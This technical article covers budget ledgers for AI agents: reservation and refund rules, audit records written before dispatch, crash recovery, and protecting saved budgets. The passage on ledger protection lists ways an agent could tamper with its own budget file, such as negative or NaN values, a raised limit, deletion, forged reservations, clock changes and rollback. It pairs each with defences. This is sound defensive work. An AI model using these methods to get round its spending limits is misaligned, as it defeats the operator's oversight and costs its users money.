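Short lifetimes free the money sooner, though not quite as soon as Cycles suggests. Its example has a 20-second lifetime, a heartbeat every 10 seconds and a crash at 25 seconds, and it estimates that the money stays locked for about 10 seconds after the crash. But each heartbeat extends the existing expiry, and must add at least 10 seconds to keep pace. Even at that minimum, heartbeats at 10 and 20 seconds move the expiry to 40 seconds, and the grace period moves it to 45. The money therefore stays locked for 20 seconds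 after the crash, still far less than the nine minutes possible with a fixed ten-minute lifetime.

After a restart, a worker using Cycles can find its reservation through the idempotency key, provided it saved the key before reserving. The worker then commits or releases the reservation depending on whether the work completed, but unfinished work can still have cost money. The worker should therefore release the reservation only if it never sent the request, and otherwise look up the charge. An operator can also list old open reservations and close them by hand after checking the bill.

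Khan's rule locks up more of the budget than necessary because a failed call forfeits its receipt even when the request never left the machine. During a network outage, 25 failed connections at $0.40 each would use up the $10.00 budget even though nothing was spent. A worker that drops its own budget in a crash also forfeits whatever it had not yet spent.

OpenAI's block is stricter than the arithmetic requires. If the lost call can cost at most $1.00, the other $0.50 is safe to spend. For a support ticket with a $0.02 budget, abandoning the run wastes little money and avoids writing recovery code. A run that has already done hours of work should keep the reservation and continue, unless the error suggests that the estimate was wrong.

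### Commits that arrive too late

Sometimes the worker is still running but has lost its connection to the ledger. Suppose worker A's reservation expires and the ledger refunds $1.00. Worker B then spends $1.40, which brings S to $9.90. A reconnects and tries to commit $0.60 for a call that finished long ago.

Cycles rejects this commit with error 410 and advises the client either to retry with a new reservation, if the work succeeded, or to accept the loss. The new reservation should pay for the finished call without running it again. Here the ledger refuses the new reservation too, because $9.90 + $0.60 exceeds the $10.00 limit. The customer owes $10.50, but the ledger stays at $9.90.

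Cycles has a better method, called an event, which debits the budget directly without a reservation. With the overdraft policy and a large enough overdraft limit, the event brings recorded spending to $10.50 and blocks further reservations. A simpler ledger could keep the expired reservation's record and accept the late commit, whatever the balance. Neither method can undo the overspending, which the refund on expiry made possible.

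The same problem can arise when the worker has the cost but the commit gets lost. The Cycles client for Rust stops its heartbeat before it sends the commit. If the commit doesn't arrive and nothing retries it, the reservation expires and the server refunds the full $1.00 for a call that succeeded.

### Double and oversized refunds

A refund that runs twice can release another worker's money. Suppose A and B have each reserved $0.50 at S = $8.50, so R = $1.00. A cancels before dispatch, and a bug refunds its $0.50 twice. R falls to zero while B's call is still in progress, and the ledger now shows $1.50 available. If a third worker spends all of that and B spends its $0.50, the total reaches $10.50.

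The *budget* package limits R to zero or above to contain double refunds. This floor doesn't help here, because the second refund takes R exactly to zero. The package's release function identifies the run and the amount but not the reservation, so it can't detect that A's money has already been returned. If A had been the only worker, the floor would have prevented a negative R but also removed the clearest sign of the bug.

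The remedy is to give each reservation its own record, which the program can close only once:

```
settle(id, actual):
    atomically:
        r = reservation with this id
        if r is missing or closed, or actual < 0:
            return error
        R = R − r.amount
        S = S + actual
        close r
        if actual > r.amount:
            block the run
```

OpenAI's controller works much like this and rejects a second settlement. In Cycles, a client that resends a release under the same idempotency key receives the original response, but a new attempt to close a finished reservation produces an error. With the Rust libraries, the compiler also rejects a second commit through the same handle.

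An oversized refund can erase the record of earlier spending. One test for rig-compose's simple budget reserves 5 units out of 10 and then releases 100. The test passes because the available amount stops at 10, the budget's capacity. But if the agent had already used 8 of those units, the same mistake would restore them too. A programmer could easily make this error by confusing dollars with cents. It is safer for the caller to name the reservation and let the ledger look up the amount, as Cycles does for releases. The pseudocode also checks for negative costs, because a call recorded as costing −$5.00 would return $6.00 from a $1.00 reservation. These measures don't protect against someone who can write forged reservations into the ledger.

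Refunds also have to go back to the budget period they came from. Suppose a call reserves $1.00 from Monday's budget just before midnight, finishes on Tuesday, and costs $0.60. The unused $0.40 belongs to Monday, and crediting it to Tuesday would raise Tuesday's limit from $10.00 to $10.40. elloloop prevents this by storing the exact budget entry with each reservation and forbidding later steps from recalculating it from the current time.

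A floor on the available balance can hide an overrun, just as a floor on R hides a double refund. rig-compose's token budget subtracts any excess cost from the available amount but stops at zero. In dollar terms, suppose A has reserved $1.00 and B $0.50 at S = $8.50, so nothing is available. A's call costs $1.30, which should take the balance to −$0.30, but the floor leaves it at zero. B then cancels before dispatch and gets $0.50 back. The ledger now shows $0.50 available when only $0.20 is left, and spending the full $0.50 would bring total spending to $10.30.

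A ledger should let the balance go negative and refuse new reservations until someone investigates. The program can also check for lost amounts whenever no reservations are open, because S plus the available balance should then equal L. In this example the sum is $9.80 + $0.50 = $10.30, which reveals the missing $0.30 before the agent spends it.

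## Writing the audit record before committing the spend

Comparing S plus the available balance with L can reveal a missing $0.30, but not which action cost it or why the agent took that action. Those answers have to come from an audit log, which the program adds to and never rewrites. A simple rule ties the ledger to the log:

1. Reserve the money.
2. Write the audit record.
3. If the write succeeded, commit the spend. If it failed, refund the reservation.

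Writing the audit record first is meant to ensure that every committed spend has an explanation. *Cedulon* (2026), a draft specification for auditing agents' payments, would let an auditor check whether policy allowed a payment, which offer the agent accepted and what the seller delivered. Without such records, an agent stuck in a loop can empty an account through payments that all carry valid signatures.

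SBO3L's *Multi-scope budget* describes software that applies the rule strictly. The software changes the budget and adds the audit entry in one database transaction, and only then sends the agent its approval. If the database can't store the entry, the budget doesn't change.

The three steps don't include the action itself. The safety of the refund depends on whether the program writes the record before or after it sends the request.

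### When the refund is correct

Suppose the agent with the $10.00 budget is at S = $8.50 and reserves $1.00. The program tries to write the audit record before it sends the request to the provider, but the write fails. The program then drops the action and refunds the $1.00. The full refund is correct because the provider never received a request, so the cost is certainly zero.

Now suppose the program sends the request first and writes the record when the reply arrives. If that write fails, the provider has already charged. The refund puts the available balance back to $1.50, the next action passes the same check, and its record fails too. If the log stays down for twenty actions of $1.00 each, the totals are

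actual spending = $8.50 + 20 × $1.00 = $28.50

spending in the ledger = $8.50

The overshoot is $18.50 and grows by $1.00 with every further action. The rule technically still holds, because every dollar in S has a record, but the ledger omits the twenty dollars spent without one. Because the log failed to record those twenty calls, the first sign of trouble may be the provider's bill.

Libraries that refund on any error make this mistake easy. *Snipz*, a Python budget library, reserves money for a block of code and releases it if the block raises an exception. In its sample code, the block calls the model and then calculates the price of the reply. If that calculation fails, or if a developer adds an audit write before it and the write fails, the library releases the reserved money even though the provider has already charged for the call. The documented guarantee that spending never exceeds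 the cap doesn't hold in this case.

### An intent record and an outcome record

The safer design uses two records, with the dispatch between them:

```
run_action(action, c):
    atomically:
        reserve c
        write the intent record
    if either failed: drop the action, keep nothing reserved
    mark the reservation as dispatched, or drop the action
    send the request and wait for the reply
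    write the outcome record
    if that succeeded:
        commit the actual cost and refund the rest
    else:
        count the full c against the limit
        freeze the run
```

Suppose the action costs $0.60 and the program fails to write the outcome record. The program still has the $0.60 in memory, but no stored evidence supports it, so the ledger counts the full $1.00. S becomes $9.50, which is $0.40 more than the customer owes. Once the log works again, the program can write the missing record, correct the cost to $0.60 and unfreeze the run. If the reply showed a cost above $1.00, the ledger should count the higher figure.

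If the log and the ledger share a database, the program may be unable to write to either. The $1.00 then stays in R, which leaves the same $0.50 available.

The full charge keeps spending within the limit, because even if the run continued, its next actions would have to fit within the remaining $0.50. The freeze limits how many actions can lack an outcome record. Without it, an agent early in its run could spend most of its $10.00 with no outcome records. With it, only actions already in progress when the log failed can lack one. Three workers could leave three such actions, and each would still have an intent record of what the agent meant to do and how much it reserved.

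When the log is completely down, the program can't write the next intent record, so the run stops even without the explicit freeze. The freeze is needed when the log fails only some of the time, or when the program stores the two kinds of record in different places.

Databases use a similar technique called write-ahead logging. *LogAct* (2026), a proposal for building agents around shared logs, explains that a database writes a description of each transaction to a log before it changes the data. After a crash, it can use the log to finish or undo the interrupted work. An agent can also log each action before taking it, but it can't recover in the same way. *LogAct* points out that an agent's actions have no predefined undo, and that the model chooses each next step as it goes. Asking the model again costs more money and may produce a different step. A program that needs to resume after a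 crash should therefore save the model's reply with the outcome record, so that it can reuse the reply the customer has already paid for.

*L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents that modify themselves, keeps everything in one log, including tool calls, results, budget changes and the provider's token counts. It stores each record before anything the record authorises leaves the process. Only one component writes to the log, so two workers can't interleave their entries.

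A budget system should treat the intent record as stored only once it has been forced onto the disk, and should send the request only after that. Forcing the write usually takes milliseconds. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes the program that surrounds a model and runs its tools. That program logs any call with side effects before the tool starts, but it only hands the record to the operating system. The record survives if the program crashes, but a power cut can erase it after the request has left the machine.

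### What a crash leaves behind

A crash can interrupt the sequence at any point, and the recovery program can use only the stored records. The table again starts at S = $8.50, with a $1.00 reservation for an action that costs $0.60 if it runs.

| When the program stops | What it leaves in storage | What recovery should do | Available afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reserving | Nothing about this action | Nothing | $1.50 |
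| After reserving, before the intent record | An unmarked reservation | Refund $1.00 | $1.50 |
| After the intent record, before the dispatch mark | An unmarked reservation and an intent record | Refund $1.00 | $1.50 |
| After the dispatch mark, before sending | A marked reservation and an intent record | Keep $1.00 counted | $0.50 |
| After sending, before the reply | A marked reservation and an intent record | Keep $1.00 counted | $0.50 |
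| After the reply, before the outcome record | A marked reservation and an intent record | Keep $1.00 counted | $0.50 |
| After the outcome record, before the commit | Both records and an open reservation | Commit $0.60 and refund $0.40 | $0.90 |
| After the commit | Both records and a closed reservation | Nothing | $0.90 |

If one transaction writes both the reservation and the intent record, a crash can't leave one without the other. The same is true of the outcome record and the commit. A program that keeps its log and its ledger in different stores has to handle every row.

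Three of the rows leave identical records, although the customer owes nothing in one and $0.60 in another. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), a study of duplicate actions by agents, analyses this situation. Since the recovery program can't distinguish these cases, it can only gather evidence (by reading, waiting or asking a person) or choose an action that is safe in all three, such as keeping the $1.00 counted.

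An order missing from the seller's records may still go through. Suppose an agent orders an item for $1.00 and crashes. After restarting, it finds no order in the seller's records and buys the item again. If the seller was slow to process the first request, the customer now has two orders. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* proves that checking afterwards can't guarantee a single purchase when the original request may still take effect late. Resending the request with the same idempotency key can guarantee it, if the service recognises repeats. The study counts a duplicate charge even if the seller later refunds it, because the customer was still charged twice.

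The same delay affects the ledger. If an order is missing from the seller's records, the program can refund the reservation only once the seller can no longer act on the request.

Some tools write a single record, after the call. *leash* (2026), a program that sits between an agent and its model provider, counts a call only once its journal contains an entry for it. This lets the total survive a restart, which isn't true of many budgets. But a crash at any point before the entry is written leaves no record of the call, and the provider may charge for it even if the model was still writing. Several calls in progress could be lost this way, although the documentation says a crash can lose at most one, and only in the narrow window between the response and the journal entry. An intent record written before each call would show which calls were in progress.

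The program in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* is more cautious. After a crash, it either marks any call that has no result "outcome unknown, check before repeating" or does not continue until a person has resolved the matter. It also marks calls that never started this way, so a budget that relied on these notices instead of the separate dispatch mark would hold money it could safely refund.

### How Agent libOS orders the steps

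Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, sets out a protocol of this kind in detail. Agent libOS is a software layer that runs agents and controls their access to files, models and outside services. Its budgets count calls, tokens, bytes and computing time, not dollars, but the same steps work for money. Each action goes through five:

1. **Define the action.** The runtime works out exactly what the request will affect, which agent is asking and, where a budget applies, the most it could use.
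2. **Prepare.** In one database transaction, the runtime checks permission again, reserves any limited-use permissions and the budget, writes the intent record and links it to the operation that led to it. No provider code has run yet.
3. **Dispatch.** Permissions and targets may have changed since the preparation, so the runtime checks them once more and then sends the request.
4. **Classify.** The runtime classes the outcome as committed, failed or unknown. It normally stores the final state, the audit record and the links between them before it returns anything to the agent.
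5. **Settle.** The runtime compares the reservation with the measured use and closes it.

If a request certainly never started, the runtime returns its reservation in full. A call that failed after dispatch doesn't qualify, because under Zhang's rule a missing response, a timeout or a dead process is never evidence that nothing happened. When an action's outcome is unknown, the runtime charges the reserved maximum unless it has a better measurement, because the true use could be that high.

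If the program classifies the outcome before settling the charge, a crash between the two steps leaves the reservation open and an outcome record that shows what to charge, as in the seventh row of the table. If it settles first, a crash could leave a settled charge with no explanation.

Zhang guarantees that every dispatch has an intent record and passed the checks, but not that every action happens exactly once. The database can change its own tables as a unit, but a model provider or a shop can't take part in that transaction, and a rollback on the customer's machine won't undo a purchase. Zhang therefore does not claim that the runtime's records and the provider's actions succeed or fail together. *L3M* has the same limitation, since an action and the record of its result are still two operations with a gap between them.

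A developer made the same point in a discussion under *The check-then-act race condition hiding in most "AI agent spend gate" designs* (2026), a post on the forum Indie Hackers. The local log can show that the program authorised a payment and reserved the money correctly, but only the provider can confirm whether the payment happened.

After a restart, Agent libOS never resends a request just because no result came back. If the operator has installed code to look up the provider's receipts, Agent libOS runs it before clearing leftover reservations, since a receipt may show that a request never started. It flags tasks with unresolved actions for the operator's attention.

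Zhang tested recovery by stopping worker processes at six points in the sequence while a test provider kept its own record on disk. In all six cases, the runtime dispatched each action at most once and did not guess at unknown results. In another test, the runtime restarted with 100,000 past actions on file and dealt with all 1,000 that were still pending. These tests, run by the protocol's own developer, show that the recovery logic works as designed, but they do not measure how often real providers leave an outcome unknown.

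The protocol would need one change to work for dollars: each reservation would have to cover every attempt the model call is allowed. Agent libOS makes one reservation per call, even if the call takes several attempts. In Zhang's trials with a live model, 189 calls took 195 attempts.

Schrock (2026) reaches the same rule for unknown outcomes in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, an individual draft with no official standing, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. The draft allows a refund only if the program can prove that the action never reached the point where it might have had an outside effect. Otherwise the program must record the outcome as indeterminate and charge the budget. Schrock accepts that this will sometimes stop an agent that had money left, and considers that safer than spending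 the same money twice.

Schrock's protocol also charges the full reservation when an action succeeds. That suits a purchase at a fixed price, but it would waste most of the $10.00 agent's budget, because its model calls usually cost far less than their reservations.

### Whether to stop when the log fails

If a system refuses to act when it can't write a log, a logging fault becomes an outage. Established guidance doesn't require systems to refuse. Control AU-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from NIST, the US standards agency, requires an organisation to alert someone when logging fails and lets it decide what else to do. The examples include overwriting the oldest records, shutting the system down and no longer generating records.

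A stricter addition, AU-5(4), calls for a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a reduced mode of operation unless another log is available. CSF Tools' *AU-5*, an online reference to the control, shows that this addition is not in any of the baselines, the standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. Even a high-impact system can therefore follow its baseline without shutting down. NIST explains that keeping the organisation running may matter more than the missing records.

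Tarleton State University's *AU-5* policy lets a system either overwrite its oldest records or shut down. Overwriting is a poor choice for a spend budget because the oldest record may be the intent record for an action that is still open.

SQL Server, Microsoft's database, makes the choice explicit. Microsoft's *CREATE SERVER AUDIT* describes three settings for a failed audit log:

| Setting | What SQL Server does | The equivalent for a spending agent |
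|---|---|---|
| CONTINUE (the default) | Carries on without keeping audit records | Keeps spending without explanations |
| FAIL_OPERATION | Rejects only the actions that need an audit record | Refuses paid actions but allows free ones |
| SHUTDOWN | Stops the whole server | Stops the agent and everything around it |

FAIL_OPERATION is the best model for most agents. The agent can't spend, but it can still save its files and report what it has finished. A complete shutdown might also stop the program that reconciles open reservations.

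By default, SQL Server may wait up to a second before it processes audit entries. The agent in the Mandiant case was spending about $14 a second, so that delay could leave more than the $10.00 budget unrecorded. An intent record needs a synchronous write, which SQL Server provides when the delay is set to zero. SQL Server can also set aside disk space for an audit file in advance. An agent's log could do the same for each outcome record before dispatch, so that a full disk can't block the record of a call the customer has already paid for.

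There are good reasons to let agents keep working when the audit log fails. If every agent depends on one log, a fault in it stops all of them, and anyone who can fill its disk can cause that fault on purpose. The loss from a halted service may be far larger than the value of a few missing records. But nobody can reliably reconstruct a decision that the program never recorded, and an attacker would most like the agent to spend while nothing is being logged.

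The operator can resolve much of this dispute by always counting the charge in the ledger and treating only whether the run continues as a policy choice. If the log fails at S = $8.50 while the ledger still works, an agent that counts every charge can spend at most another $1.50 with no log entry to explain it. An operator might accept that for model calls but not for purchases. The refund rule fails because it lets the agent continue without counting those charges.

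shyanming, in *Your Agent Needs an Allowance*, offers a working principle for such choices: "telemetry fails open; gates fail closed". In shyanming's system, usage counters sit in a fast cache, and customers can keep working if the cache fails. The flag that pauses an agent sits in a durable database, so a fault can't clear it. By this principle, a dashboard may lose data during an outage, but the intent record is a gate because the dispatch depends on it. With a hard limit, the spending counters are part of the gate too, so they can't be allowed to lapse as shyanming's do.

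NIST also describes a second log that takes over when the main one fails, which avoids the choice. For an agent, the backup could be as basic as a local file that holds the reservation's ID, the amount, the action and the outcome until the main log returns. The run needs to stop only if both logs fail.

### What the records must contain

NIST lists six items for any audit record: what happened, when, where, the source of the event, its outcome and who or what was involved. *WIMSE Authorization Evidence* (2026), another internet draft, repeats a proposed minimum for AI agents that adds the person or system the agent was acting for, the tool, the decision and an ID that links related entries. Neither list includes an amount of money, so a budget's audit records need to add one.

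Schrock's draft comes closer, with the exact action, the amount, its currency and decimal scale, the time of the reservation and the final outcome. Combined with what the ledger needs for recovery, this gives four kinds of record:

| Record | When the program writes it | What it should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Before dispatch | The agent and whoever it acts for, the exact action, the reservation and idempotency key, the estimate and the prices behind it, and the rule that allowed it |
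| Outcome | After dispatch | The reservation, the result, the usage and actual cost, the provider's ID for the request, and the refund |
| Refusal | When a check rejects the action | The action, its estimated cost, the available balance, and the limit or rule that blocked it |
| Expiry | When a reservation lapses | The reservation, the rule that set its lifetime, whether the program dispatched the request, and where the money went |

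Each record also needs a time and the ID of the run.

Many logs record only actions, so they omit refused actions and permissions that expire unused. For this reason, *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026) recommends recording decisions instead. It is also an individual IETF draft, not a standard. Refusals and expiries are useful evidence for a budget. Forty refusals in a row could mean that the limit is too low or that the agent is looking for a way around it.

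SBO3L records a refusal along with the limit that caused it. If a program that copies this design writes the refusal inside the transaction it then rolls back, the database removes the record along with the reservation.

B also recommends writing a record when an action enters a state, because an action that never ends would otherwise leave no record. An intent record with no outcome record then means the action is still open, and the log identifies the agent responsible. The log doesn't show whether the worker is making progress, so the program still needs heartbeats.

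For expiries, the draft recommends recording the rule behind the deadline, such as "three times the longest expected call", as well as the time itself. An auditor needs the rule to check the deadline against the workload. B cites a mailing-list measurement in which an overly short deadline cut off about three-quarters of long-running work. In a spending log, such a deadline would make ordinary slow calls look like failures.

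Matching records don't prove that a program approved a purchase before paying for it. Suppose the agent's log contains an approval for a $1.00 purchase, and the seller has a receipt for the same item and amount. The program could have paid first and written the approval afterwards. B calls a match between the records correspondence, and proof that the decision came first precedence. A timestamp from the program's own clock doesn't prove precedence, because the program could have written any time in the log.

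One way to prove that the decision came before the payment is to create an unpredictable, single-use value at the moment of the decision and make the payment impossible without it. If the seller's receipt includes that value, the payment must have come after the decision. A random idempotency key could serve this purpose if only the ledger service can create keys and reach the seller, and if it stores the intent record before it releases each key. The value should also expire, or an agent could act on a decision made weeks earlier. Where no such evidence exists, B says the record should state that it shows only that the decision and payment match, not which came first. This all assumes that nobody can rewrite the log later, which requires separate protection.

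A full record can also expose personal details in prompts and purchases. Schrock requires operators to leave the secret tokens that control a reservation out of any evidence they share with others. *leash* keeps usage figures, times, reasons for stopping and a fingerprint of the content, but never the text of a request or reply. An auditor can use the fingerprint to confirm that a given text is the one the agent sent, but neither an auditor nor a restarted run can recover the text from it. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text in a separate store with tighter access and an earlier deletion date, and put only its fingerprint in the permanent log.

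## Protecting the saved budget from alteration

Crash recovery works only if the program reads back what it last wrote. If the $10.00 agent keeps its counter only in memory and crashes at S = $9.10, it has another $10.00 to spend after a restart. After five such crashes, it would have spent $45.50 and would again have a full budget.

The journal that *leash* keeps on disk prevents this reset only if the operator gives the run a fixed name. *leash* picks a random name by default, so a supervisor that repeats the original command starts a new budget each time.

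Saving the ledger creates a weakness, because anyone who can edit the saved copy can change the limit. By default, *leash* keeps its ledger in a file in the user's home directory. It can also start the agent as a child process, which normally runs under the same user account. An agent that can run commands could therefore edit its own ledger. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) documents cases of agents working around restrictions.

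### Seven changes to one small file

Suppose the agent has made 70 calls at $0.13 each, and the program has saved this file:

```
{"limit": 10, "spent": 9.10}
```

The agent has $0.90 left. The table shows what happens if someone changes the file, or the conditions around it, before the program next loads it.

| Change | Available after loading | Total the agent can spend |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.90 | $10.00 |
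| Set "spent" to −90 | $100.00 | $109.10 |
| Set "spent" to a not-a-number value | Undefined | No limit |
| Raise "limit" to 1,000 | $990.90 | $1,000.00 |
| Delete the file | $10.00 | $19.10 |
| Forge a $5.00 reservation, which the program then refunds | $5.90 | $15.00 |
| Move the clock to tomorrow, if the limit is daily | $10.00 | $19.10 in one day |
| Put back the copy saved after ten calls | $8.70 | $17.80 |

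Not-a-number, or NaN, is a floating-point value that results from calculations such as zero divided by zero. Every greater-than or less-than comparison with it is false. If the saved budget contains NaN, a program that refuses an action when S + R + c > L will never refuse again. The reservation pseudocode given earlier has this flaw if its amounts are floating-point numbers. Adding a cost to NaN gives NaN, so the fault survives every later save. The JSON standard doesn't allow NaN, but Python's built-in JSON parser accepts it by default. An ordinary bug in a price calculation could also put NaN in the saved budget.

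Forging a reservation requires a saved file that also lists open reservations. Someone adds a $5.00 entry with no dispatch mark and leaves R unchanged. After a restart, the recovery code finds a reservation that the program never dispatched and refunds it, as it should with a genuine one. R falls to −$5.00 and the available balance rises by $5.00. Khan's proof limits each refund to the reservation minus the actual charge. This rules out an oversized refund on a genuine reservation, but a forger can make the reservation itself any size.

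A rollback replaces the saved budget with an older copy whose values are all genuine. It need not be malicious. An administrator who restores yesterday's backup also restores yesterday's balance, but this does not reverse the provider's charges since then.

Agent software often saves checkpoints, copies of an agent's state from which the agent can resume or branch, and restoring one can also roll back the balance. If the balance is part of the checkpoint, ten branches from the copy with $8.70 left could spend $87.00 in total. In Agent libOS, as Zhang describes it, restoring a checkpoint keeps the existing record of outside actions. When an operator branches a new agent from a checkpoint, the runtime reserves the new agent's budget from the current parent's budget, so branching can't increase the total.

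### Which defence stops which change

Here "stops" means the change gives the agent no extra money. Each row considers one defence on its own, except the sixth, which builds on the fifth.

| Defence | Negative or NaN | Raised limit | Deleted file | Forged reservation | Moved clock | Older copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage the agent's account can't write | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | Only with a separate clock | Stops |
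| Range and type checks | Stops | Only with a second copy of the limit | Misses | Stops | Misses | Misses |
| Refusal to start without a saved ledger | Misses | Misses | Stops | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Keyed checksum | Stops | Stops | Misses | Stops | Misses | Misses |
| Signed, hash-chained log | Stops | Stops | Misses | Stops | Misses | Misses |
| The same log, with its latest hash held elsewhere | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | Misses | Stops |
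| Comparison with the provider's bill | Detects later | Only with a second copy of the limit | Detects later | Detects later | Detects later | Detects later |

### Storage the agent cannot write

The most useful defence is to keep the ledger under an account that the agent can't use. On Unix-like systems, making the ledger read-only isn't enough, because an agent that can write to the directory containing it can still delete the file and put another in its place.

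A database or small ledger service on another machine is safer than a local file, and *leash* can use a Postgres database in this way. The service should offer only the operations the budget needs, such as reserve and commit. Only the code around the agent should hold the password, because an agent that could commit its own costs could report every call as $0.00 without altering any stored value.

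The start-up settings need the same protection. *leash* takes its limit and the location of its ledger from command-line options or environment variables. Someone who can edit the launch script can raise the limit or point *leash* at an empty ledger without altering the original one.

For a daily limit, the ledger service should use its own clock and ignore any time the agent's machine supplies. It should also start a new period only after enough time has passed on a timer that counts elapsed seconds and isn't affected by date changes.

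With the ledger, settings and clock out of the agent's reach, the agent can't make any of the seven changes. The other defences are still useful because bugs, restored backups and other people can also change a ledger, and some operators have to run everything under one account.

### Checks on loading

Before it uses a saved ledger, the program can test whether the values are possible:

```
load():
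    if the ledger is missing or unreadable: stop
    if a field is missing, repeated or unknown: stop
    if an amount is not a whole number of units: stop
    if S < 0 or R < 0: stop
    if L differs from the operator's own setting: stop
    if an open reservation is zero or negative: stop
    if R differs from the sum of open reservations: stop
```

Money stored as whole numbers of a small unit, as in Khan's software, cannot be NaN. A program that has to use floating-point numbers can reverse the test and admit an action only if S + R + c ≤ L. If the ledger contains NaN, that comparison is also false, so the program refuses every action.

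Parsers handle repeated fields differently. Suppose a file contains "spent" twice, first as 9.10 and then as 0. A checking tool that keeps the first value would approve the file, but a program that keeps the last would treat the budget as unused. *The Delegation HTTP Authentication Scheme for Request-Bound Authority* (McGraw, 2026), an individual IETF draft about signed budget statements, requires the receiver to reject repeated fields before it uses any value. The draft also represents amounts as decimal text instead of floating-point numbers and requires the receiver to reject any amount it can't parse unambiguously.

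The last line of the pseudocode guards against the forged reservation. If the forger does not change R, R no longer matches the list and the program stops. If the forger also raises R by $5.00, the later refund only returns R to its original value, so the agent gains nothing.

The program should not treat S > L as invalid, because a call that cost more than its reservation can take spending above the limit. It should load the spending figure unchanged and refuse paid actions.

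These tests catch impossible values but not false ones. A file that shows $1.30 spent passes all of them. So does a file in which someone has removed the dispatch mark from a genuine $1.00 reservation. The recovery code then refunds money the provider may already have charged.

### Refusing to start

Many programs create a default file when they can't find their saved one. If a budget program does this, deleting the ledger resets the budget. Only the operator should be able to create a ledger, using a separate command that fails if the run already has one. If the program starts any other way and can't find a valid ledger, it should refuse all spending.

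McGraw applies the same rule to a service that keeps a list of the signed statements it has accepted. If the service loses the list, it must reject requests that depend on the list, because it can no longer detect repeats. Agent libOS will not start if the code for repairing an interrupted action is missing.

The drawback is that a damaged file stops a healthy agent. A power cut during a save would be a common cause of damage, but the program can prevent this by writing a complete new copy, forcing it to disk and then renaming it over the old one. If the ledger is lost anyway, someone can rebuild the balance from the audit log and the provider's records. An operator in a hurry can instead set S equal to L and grant a small increase, which limits new spending to that amount.

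### Why a checksum alone is not enough

A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find a second file with the same fingerprint. A program could save the ledger's fingerprint next to the ledger, then recalculate it on loading and check that the two fingerprints match. This detects accidental damage but not deliberate changes, because anyone who edits the ledger can also replace the saved fingerprint.

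A keyed checksum adds a secret. The usual construction, called HMAC, mixes a key into the calculation:

tag = HMAC(key, ledger contents)

Without the key, nobody can calculate the right tag for a changed file. The program won't load a ledger whose tag doesn't match, so it rejects a plausible false value such as $1.30 as well as an impossible one such as −90. The tagged contents should include the run's ID, or someone could substitute the ledger and tag of a different run that has spent less.

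A key the agent can read doesn't protect the ledger, because the agent can edit the ledger and calculate a matching tag. This rules out the easy places to keep a key, such as the program's source code, an environment variable that the agent inherits or a file under the same account. *Proof-of-Behavior Protocol for Autonomous AI Agents* (Dembowski, 2026), another individual internet draft, recommends storing an agent's signing key in a file that only its owner can read. This stops other accounts from reading the key, but it doesn't stop the agent if the agent's command-line tool runs as the file's owner.

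The key therefore has to be stored where the agent's account can't reach it. An operator who has such a place could usually keep the whole ledger there, which is simpler. The keyed checksum is most useful when the ledger has to be kept in storage that other people or programs can write to, such as a shared database or cloud folder.

Keeping the key secure doesn't prevent rollback, in which someone replaces the current ledger with an older one. After ten calls, the program saved a ledger showing $1.30 and calculated a tag for it. After 70 calls, it saved one showing $9.10 with a different tag. If someone restores the old ledger together with its old tag, the two still match, because the program produced both. Adding a date or version number to the file doesn't help, because the program has nothing to compare it with.

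### Hash-chained logs

Instead of trusting a stored total, the program can recompute S from its audit log each time it starts. A hash chain makes changes to that log visible. Each entry contains the fingerprint of the one before it:

h₁ = H(entry 1)

hₙ = H(entry n, hₙ₋₁)

If someone changes the cost in entry 40 from $0.60 to $0.06, the entry's fingerprint changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 41. Removing or reordering entries in the middle breaks the chain in the same way.

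In Dembowski's protocol, every log entry is a receipt that contains the SHA-256 fingerprint of the previous receipt and a digital signature. A digital signature works like a keyed checksum, but it uses a private key for signing and a public key for checking, so an auditor can check the log without being able to forge it. The auditor confirms that the first receipt has no predecessor, each later receipt contains the correct fingerprint of the one before it, and every signature is valid.

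Without the signatures, someone who changes entry 40 can recalculate every fingerprint after it. Dembowski aims to prevent either the agent or its operator from changing a recorded action undetected, but acknowledges that anyone with write access and the signing key can rewrite the whole chain. Since the protocol signs each receipt with the agent's own key, it can't meet this goal unless someone outside keeps a copy of the chain's fingerprints.

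A log can be append-only without being protected. *leash* adds entries to its journal and never changes old ones, but that behavior doesn't prevent another program with access to the file from changing them. Zhang states that Agent libOS's audit history is append-only through the runtime's own functions and has no cryptographic protection against a database administrator.

Recomputing the total takes little time if the program does it only at start-up. In the *leash* developers' own measurements, rereading a journal of 10,000 entries added about 23 milliseconds to every call. Keeping the total in memory reduced the overhead to 0.3 milliseconds.

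Cutting off the end of a hash-chained log leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. A log with an intent record and an outcome record for each call has 140 entries after 70 calls. The first 20 entries, from the first ten calls, pass every test in Dembowski's verification procedure and add up to $1.30. A hash chain by itself is therefore no better than a keyed checksum at stopping rollback.

### Holding the latest state elsewhere

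To detect rollback, the program needs at least one value that the attacker can't roll back along with the ledger. The simplest is a counter that can only go up, kept in a separate store. The program increases the counter with every save and writes the same number into the ledger. If the counter is at 140 and the ledger says 20, the ledger is an old copy and the program refuses to start.

Storing the log's latest fingerprint, called its head, is better than storing the last entry number alone. After a crash, two different genuine logs can both end at entry 88, and the fingerprint is needed to distinguish them.

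The log and its head are in different places, so a crash can fall between the two writes. The order that handles this safely is:

1. Write the log entry.
2. Update the head.
3. Dispatch the request.

When the program loads, it requires the log to contain the stored head. The log may have entries after the head, because the program may have crashed before updating it, but those entries must carry valid signatures. If someone removes them, any reservation among them belongs to a request that the program never sent. If the program instead updated the head before writing the log entry, an ordinary crash between the two steps would leave the log one entry short of the head, and the program couldn't distinguish that from a rollback.

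Updating the head before every request usually takes milliseconds. If an operator updated it only after every ten calls, someone could remove up to ten calls from the log, and those calls may have cost as much as $4.00 of the agent's $10.00 budget. Dembowski suggests publishing a fingerprint at the start and end of each session. That suits an audit trail, but someone could remove the records of all $10.00 of spending before the second fingerprint is published.

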